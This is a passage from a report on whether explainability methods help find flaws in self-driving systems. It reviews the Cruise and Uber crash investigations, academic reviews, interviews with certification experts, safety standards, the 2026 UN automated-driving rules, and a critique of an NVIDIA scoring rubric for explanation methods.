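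Cruise also showed how a company can make a recording available and still leave out the most important fact. By the morning after the crash, more than 100 employees knew that the car had dragged the pedestrian. The lawyers found that Cruise staff played, or tried to play, the full video for regulators that day but did not point out the dragging, and that connection problems probably spoiled several showings. The lawyers' report also has limits. Smith (2024) notes in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* that their clients included both Cruise and General Motors, and that they wrote nothing about General Motors' internal discussions.

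Hindsight makes the cause of a crash look easier to find than it was. In Tempe, the investigators knew which object mattered and could trace how the system had classified it over the last six seconds. The same changes in classification may have occurred on many trips that ended safely, but the NTSB gives no figure for how often. Uber's earlier record offered little warning. Its cars had been in 37 previous crashes and incidents in automated mode, but they had struck something in only two, and neither involved a pedestrian.

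Two investigated crashes and a handful of recalls also cannot show which diagnostic methods work best. Companies may use attribution, edited scenes or probes internally without mentioning them in a recall report, so their absence from the public record is not evidence that engineers never tried them or found them useless. Regulators could learn more by asking for one more experiment with each software recall. The company would rerun the recorded incidents on the repaired software, then undo only the change believed to have fixed the fault and run them again. If the bad behaviour did not return, the company would have to look for another cause.

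## Literature reviews, expert interviews and safety standards

Companies rarely explain in recall reports how they found a fault, but academic researchers publish their methods, and several reviews have collected them. Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues (2024) describe *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* as the first comprehensive systematic review of explainable AI for driving. In September 2023 they searched three databases for papers on explanation in self-driving whose titles, abstracts or keywords mentioned safety or trust. The searches returned 256 different papers on methods and 17 on general frameworks. They kept the 84 that proposed something concrete, such as an algorithm, for perception, prediction, planning or control.

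### What the driving papers tested

The review sorts the papers by how they use explanation. The counts below, taken from its tables and text, add up to 85, one more than its stated total.

| Use of explanation | How it works | Papers | With a user study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretable design | The driving software is itself simple enough to follow, like a decision tree | 22 | 3 |
| Surrogate model | A simpler model imitates the network, and people study the imitation | 10 | 4 |
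| Interpretable monitoring | A simple model checks the network's output | 13 | 0 |
| Auxiliary explanation | The network's decision comes with extra output, such as a heat map | 35 | 0 |
| Interpretable validation | An understandable method generates difficult test situations | 5 | – |

Papers had to mention safety or trust to enter the review, but few measured either in practice. Only seven of the 80 papers in the review's tables included a study with users. The evaluations used datasets, simulations or prepared scenarios. The tables list no test in which the system drove a real car, and they have no column for flaws found or crashes avoided. The text does describe one practical success, in which Nowak and colleagues used heat maps to find false detections by a network that locates charging points for buses, then used the maps in further training to make the network more robust.

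End-to-end models are the hardest driving models to inspect, yet 18 of the 20 papers about them offer auxiliary explanations, the weakest form. Kuznietsov and colleagues think these are usually too uninformative to improve safety.

Kuznietsov and colleagues nevertheless conclude that explainable AI is essential for safe self-driving. They base this on guidelines in which the European Commission and the US standards agency NIST ask for transparency. The guidelines show that regulators want explanations, but not that the available methods can supply good ones. Kuznietsov and colleagues are much more cautious about the methods, describing explanations from Shapley values, saliency maps and attention maps (which show how heavily a network weights each part of its input) as neither consistent nor necessarily correct. They also say that researchers' evaluations of these explanations are usually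 cursory.

Their own proposal, SafeX, would combine several methods so that one catches what another misses, but they have not yet built or tested it. How well it works will depend on whether the methods fail independently. If two methods each miss 20% of faults and their misses are unrelated, together they miss 4%. If both rely on the same heat map, they may miss the same faults, and the combined figure could stay close to 20%.

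The review also describes the field as it was in 2023. It barely covers generative models, although much recent work on driving concerns VLAs. Some of the gaps have since narrowed. For example, CW-Net has run on a real car, and several teams have intervened on the text or internal features of driving models.

### Scores without a pass mark

Researchers can choose from many measures of how good an explanation is. The review by Dembinsky and colleagues, which covers explainable AI in general, lists 41 groups of measures, 21 of which deal at least partly with whether an explanation is faithful. But few measures come with a threshold for a good score, and researchers have not agreed on which measures to use. Eight of the groups each come from a single paper.

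Only two groups require the researcher to know the right answer beforehand. One tests explanations of models simple enough to read, and appears in 12 papers. The other tests explanations on data with known answers, and is the most popular group, with 119 papers.

This second test is popular, but it can mislead because the "known answer" is often a person's opinion about what matters in an image. Suppose that people mark the barrier at the roadworks as the reason to move left, but the model responds only to the warning sign. A heat map that highlights the barrier would then score higher than a faithful one that highlights the sign. Dembinsky and colleagues warn that such tests tend to reward plausible explanations, whereas tests that use a planted and verified shortcut do not.

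Researchers have used 25 of the 41 groups of measures for attribution, but only six for concepts and two for written reasons, the kind of explanation a passenger is most likely to receive. Because the review deliberately leaves out tests with people, none of the 41 measures whether engineers find more faults with an explanation than without one.

### What certification experts expect

An independent body *certifies* a product by checking that it meets a standard. For *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI*, Fresz, Göbels and colleagues (2024) interviewed 15 experts between January and March 2024 about how explanations could help with certification. The experts all came from or lived in Germany, Austria or Switzerland, and the researchers recruited them through their own networks. The questions were about AI products in general, so the answers are not specific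 to cars.

The experts reported that explanations had helped them during development to find errors, check whether a model's behaviour was plausible and understand their data. Other projects had failed because the intended readers could not understand the explanations or had no time for them, or because nobody knew enough to check whether a correlation was real. Many teams chose SHAP because it was free and easy to use, although the experts doubted its reliability.

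The experts disagreed about the role of explanations in certification. Some expected it to be minor, because performance thresholds matter more or because the methods will never be robust enough for complex systems. Others, especially those who had used explanations successfully, argued that anything that exposes defects early should count as one piece of evidence among many. Almost all thought nobody can truly measure explainability, or at least not without user studies.

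Two experts raised the more basic problem that certifiers usually check whether a manufacturer's evidence has the form the standard requires, and assume that the evidence is correct. That assumption is normally safe for a strength test on a steel part, but not for a heat map. A manufacturer could submit misleading heat maps in good faith if it used a method like guided backpropagation, whose maps hardly changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomised a network's upper layers. Somebody would therefore have to check how the explanation was produced, and Fresz and colleagues point out that certifiers would need much deeper knowledge of AI to do so.

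Another expert pointed out that ordinary testing relies on the *uniformity hypothesis*, which holds that one test case can stand for a whole class of similar ones. If a hand-written rule triggers braking below a distance of 20 metres, an engineer who tests it at 15 metres can infer a good deal about how it behaves at 14 and 16. With a neural network, nobody knows in advance which cases are similar. Most people would put the same roadworks with and without cones in one class, yet PlanT 2.0 passed one and failed the other. An explanation could help by showing the boundaries between classes, but only if it is faithful.

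One expert suggested that certification may have to change altogether, so that AI is approved if its use is likely to reduce injuries overall. Waymo's crash statistics are the kind of evidence this approach would use, and they don't require any explanation of the software.

Fresz and colleagues argue that more interviews with similar experts would have added little, because the main opinions converged. But people from the same professional networks may agree for other reasons. The interviews are good evidence that these problems occur in practice, but they don't show how common the problems are.

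### What the safety standards ask for

Four documents shape most discussions of AI safety in cars.

*ISO 26262* (2018) deals with faults in electrical and electronic systems, such as a broken sensor or a programming error. It was not written for software that learns from data. A shortcut is not a fault in this sense, because every component may be working as designed.

*ISO 21448* (2022) fills this gap by covering hazards that arise because the design itself is inadequate for some situation. Engineers have to look for *triggering conditions*, the circumstances that expose such a weakness, and set a numerical acceptance criterion or validation target for each hazard. For PlanT 2.0, roadworks without cones would be a triggering condition. Fresz and colleagues add that the standard recommends analysing whether a model's decisions rest on relevant data or on artefacts, and that a company can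 make this analysis a pass/fail test. This is in effect a search for shortcuts, but an unfaithful explanation can still pass the test.

*ISO/PAS 8800* (2024) covers AI in road vehicles. Priyadershi and colleagues report that it treats explainability as a safety-related property and describes a causal chain in which a triggering condition exposes a weakness, the weakness produces an error in the AI component, and the error spreads through the system. Engineers have to identify the errors, faults and weaknesses in this chain, consider whether their data are complete and representative, and keep monitoring the system after release. The document lists techniques they can use, including counterfactual analysis and causal Bayesian networks, which combine a diagram of causes with probabilities.

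*AMLAS* (2021), from the University of York, is guidance rather than a formal standard. It describes six stages of building an *assurance case* for a machine-learning component. An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

All four describe what engineers must establish without prescribing a particular explanation method. They leave open whether a heat map, an edited scene or an ordinary test can establish it.

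### Legal requirements in late 2026

On 24 June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted the first global regulations for fully automated driving. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) explains that manufacturers must have an audited system for managing safety and show that their test methods are credible and that the car poses no unreasonable risk. The car must drive at least as well as a competent human and record safety-relevant data, and the manufacturer must monitor and report on its performance after release.

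The forum adopted two versions. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle rules, lists one as UN Regulation 185, which covers vehicle approval by national authorities. The other, a *global technical regulation*, suits countries such as the United States that do not approve vehicles before sale. It takes effect in a country only after that country writes it into law. UN News expected a starting date about a month after adoption, but The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gives January 2027.

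Both versions rely on a *safety case*, another name for an assurance case. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Sidley, notes that the draft sets no single performance figure that a car must reach. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the forum in March that the rules depend less on strict pass/fail tests than on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service.

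None of these accounts mentions a requirement to explain the driving model's decisions. A manufacturer could still include explanations in its safety case, and an assessor would have to decide what they prove. Guidance on suitable evidence was due to go to a UN working group in September 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the international motoring federation FIA welcomed the rules but called them a beginning rather than "the definitive validation of this technology".

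The EU, the UK and the US all supported the UN rules, but their own laws differ:

- The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, does not apply its requirements for high-risk AI directly to cars. It leaves them to vehicle-approval law, whose authors must take those requirements into account.
- The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets the standard at the safety of careful and competent human drivers, which is a requirement about results.
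- In the US, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA intervenes afterwards through investigations and recalls. An American representative said in January 2026 that the country would publish the draft global regulation for public comment, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

### Explaining a decision and proving safety

Atakishiyev, Salameh and colleagues (2021) write in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous Driving* that self-driving cars need to explain their decisions to comply with the law in many jurisdictions. They cite the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, as promoting a right to an explanation. Kuznietsov and colleagues consider it unclear how far the GDPR covers the automated processing of personal data in self-driving cars.

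Even a clear right to an explanation would do little to establish safety, because a passenger's question concerns one event, while a regulator needs to know about situations that have not happened yet. A car could answer every passenger satisfactorily and still fail at the next unusual roadworks. There might also be excellent evidence that a car is safe even if it cannot explain anything to its passengers.

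The two aims can even conflict. Fresz and colleagues describe counterfactual explanations that tell people who have been refused a loan what they would have to change, but that are designed to reveal too little for anyone to reconstruct the model. A safety assessor would want the information that these explanations leave out.

Atakishiyev and colleagues also expect explanations to make the public more willing to accept self-driving cars. That may be true, but Kaufman's and Omeiza's experiments showed that people's confidence can change with the wording of an explanation even when the driving stays the same. Public acceptance is therefore poor evidence that a car meets ISO 21448 or the UN rules.

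### Nineteen criteria for six methods

Priyadershi and colleagues, the NVIDIA team behind the experiment on 1,996 driving clips, examined which explanation methods could supply the evidence that safety standards require. They derived 19 criteria from passages in ISO 26262, ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 and AMLAS that call for explanatory evidence, and divided the criteria among seven stages in the life of a driving system.

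For hazard identification, for example, they ask whether a method's output:

1. contains a directed path from an input condition to a hazardous behaviour;
2. gives the size of the effect as a number;
3. controls for *confounding*, in which a third factor influences both the supposed cause and the effect;
4. lists the triggering conditions.

They then scored six methods. Two count as causal: structural causal models, the type of diagram used in the clip experiment, and causal tracing, which follows an effect back to its causes. The other four are SHAP, counterfactuals, a VLA's written reasons, and Grad-CAM, a common heat-map method for image networks. A method gets 2 points if its type of output satisfies a criterion, 1 if it partly does and 0 if it doesn't. For the criterion about a directed path, a causal diagram gets 2 because it consists of arrows. A counterfactual gets 1 because it shows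 one path at a time, and SHAP gets 0 because its output is a ranked list, which has no arrows.

| Method | Satisfied | Partly | Failed | Points out of 38 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural causal model | 16 | 3 | 0 | 35 |
| Causal tracing | 9 | 7 | 3 | 25 |
| Counterfactuals | 5 | 7 | 7 | 17 |
| Written reasons | 3 | 9 | 7 | 15 |
| SHAP | 4 | 6 | 9 | 14 |
| Grad-CAM | 2 | 3 | 14 | 7 |

For each stage, the researchers compared the best causal method with the best of the others:

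gap = (best causal score − best other score) / (2 × number of criteria).

Hazard identification has four criteria, so the maximum is 8 points. The causal diagram scored 8 and the next-best method, counterfactuals, scored 3, so the gap is (8 − 3)/8 = 62.5%. The researchers conclude that a stage requires a causal method if the gap is at least 30%, as it is here.

| Stage | Criteria | Gap |
|---|---|---|
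| Hazard identification | 4 | 62.5% |
| Safety requirements | 2 | 0% |
| Data management | 3 | 50% |
| Model development | 1 | Below 0 (written reasons score higher) |
| Model verification | 2 | 0% |
| Runtime monitoring | 3 | 0% |
| Incident investigation | 4 | 50% |

Three stages pass the threshold. They would still pass if any one score were one step lower, since the smallest gap would then be 33%.

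The researchers call the 30% threshold conservative. They write that in a stage with four criteria, the causal method can reach it only by fully satisfying at least two criteria that the others fail. That would be a gap of 4 points out of 8, or 50%, but a gap of 3 points is enough to pass. In a stage with a single criterion, a difference of one step produces a gap of 50%. The threshold is therefore less strict than they suggest, and its strictness varies between stages.

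### Full marks for a wrong diagram

The rubric scores the type of output, not whether the content is correct. Suppose darkness makes a driving model swerve, but a causal diagram wrongly shows rain as the cause. The diagram still contains an arrow from a condition to a hazardous behaviour, so it gets full marks for the directed path. In practice, the team's own diagram missed four of the seven disturbances that had changed the trajectory. Priyadershi and colleagues accept that the right type of output is necessary but not sufficient.

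The researchers' reading of the standards also affects the result. They take "causal" to mean evidence about interventions, in Pearl's sense, whereas engineers often use it to mean a well-reasoned account of how something went wrong. They acknowledge that other readings would favour causal methods less. They also describe five of the 19 criteria as their own formalisations of what the standards imply, and all five are among the 11 criteria for the three stages that passed the threshold. Changing one score at a time does not adequately test the effect of these choices, because somebody who rejects the researchers' definition of "causal" would change several scores at once.

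They also assigned the scores themselves, and all of them work for NVIDIA. They plan to have two or three outsiders score the methods independently and have promised to downgrade any verdict these raters dispute.

The six methods that Priyadershi and colleagues scored do not include the most successful approach in their own experiment, which was to compare each clip with and without a disturbance. They call this comparison correlational, but by their own definition it should count as causal evidence. It was an intervention, because the researchers added the disturbances themselves and left everything else in the clip unchanged, and it measured the size of each effect.

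They also understate how varied the existing research is. They call SHAP the most frequent method in the review by Kuznietsov and colleagues, but the review's table of surrogate models lists it for only three papers, while its text describes at least seven that use Grad-CAM. They find no structural causal models in the review, but it does include planners built on Bayesian networks and a method by Gyevnar and colleagues that simulates alternative versions of a scene to find the causes of a car's behaviour.

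The rubric is still useful for rejecting unsuitable evidence. If a manufacturer names the root cause of a crash in its safety case and supports this only with a SHAP ranking, an assessor can object without checking the numbers, because a ranking cannot distinguish a cause from a symptom. If the manufacturer submits a causal diagram instead, the assessor still has to test whether its arrows are correct, for example by changing the supposed cause and running the driving model again.

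### Why the field is still immature

Researchers have studied explanations for driving for about a decade, but still cannot say which method finds the most flaws. The best-documented reason is that they have no agreed test. Dembinsky and colleagues show that researchers have hundreds of measures but no common standard, and seldom know how a model reaches its decisions. Tests with known answers exist, such as the planted shortcuts and disturbances, but driving research lacks a shared set of models with verified flaws for testing all methods, including those that don't use explanations.

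The evidence for a lack of replication is more scattered. Kuznietsov and colleagues found one study of a network-based controller hard to reproduce because it did not describe the network. They also criticised earlier reviews, including the one by Atakishiyev and colleagues, for selecting papers in a way that nobody could repeat. Some of Fresz's interviewees complained of methods that give different results each time. But none of these sources counts how many findings other teams have tried to repeat. ThirdEye performed worse when two of its developers tested it again, which suggests that more attempts at replication would be worthwhile.

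Driving models also change faster than reviews and standards. A literature search that ended in September 2023 misses most work on VLAs, and one of Fresz's interviewees noted that members of standards committees may lack the time to follow such a new field. This explains why there is little evidence on current models, but not why researchers rarely measured failure detection on the older ones, which were available for years.

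The reviews and interviews barely cover commercial secrecy, so the evidence that it hinders research comes from other sources. Waymo gave no cause in its recall forms. Outside researchers cannot run its software, so they cannot check whether their methods work on the cars that carry passengers, but they can run basic tests on many open driving models.

Many of the papers in the review of driving research promise trustworthy cars, but only seven of the 80 in its tables studied users at all. Most measured neither users' trust nor whether explanations reveal failures. They instead reported how well the system did its task and showed a few examples of its explanations. The review therefore supports only half of the complaint, sometimes made by critics, that the field measures trust when it should measure whether explanations reveal failures.

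The more practical reason Fresz's interviewees gave is that companies often see too little value in explanations to pay for them, especially when they develop AI for an outside client. That is hard to change while nobody has shown that using explanations makes cars safer than spending the same money on more testing does.
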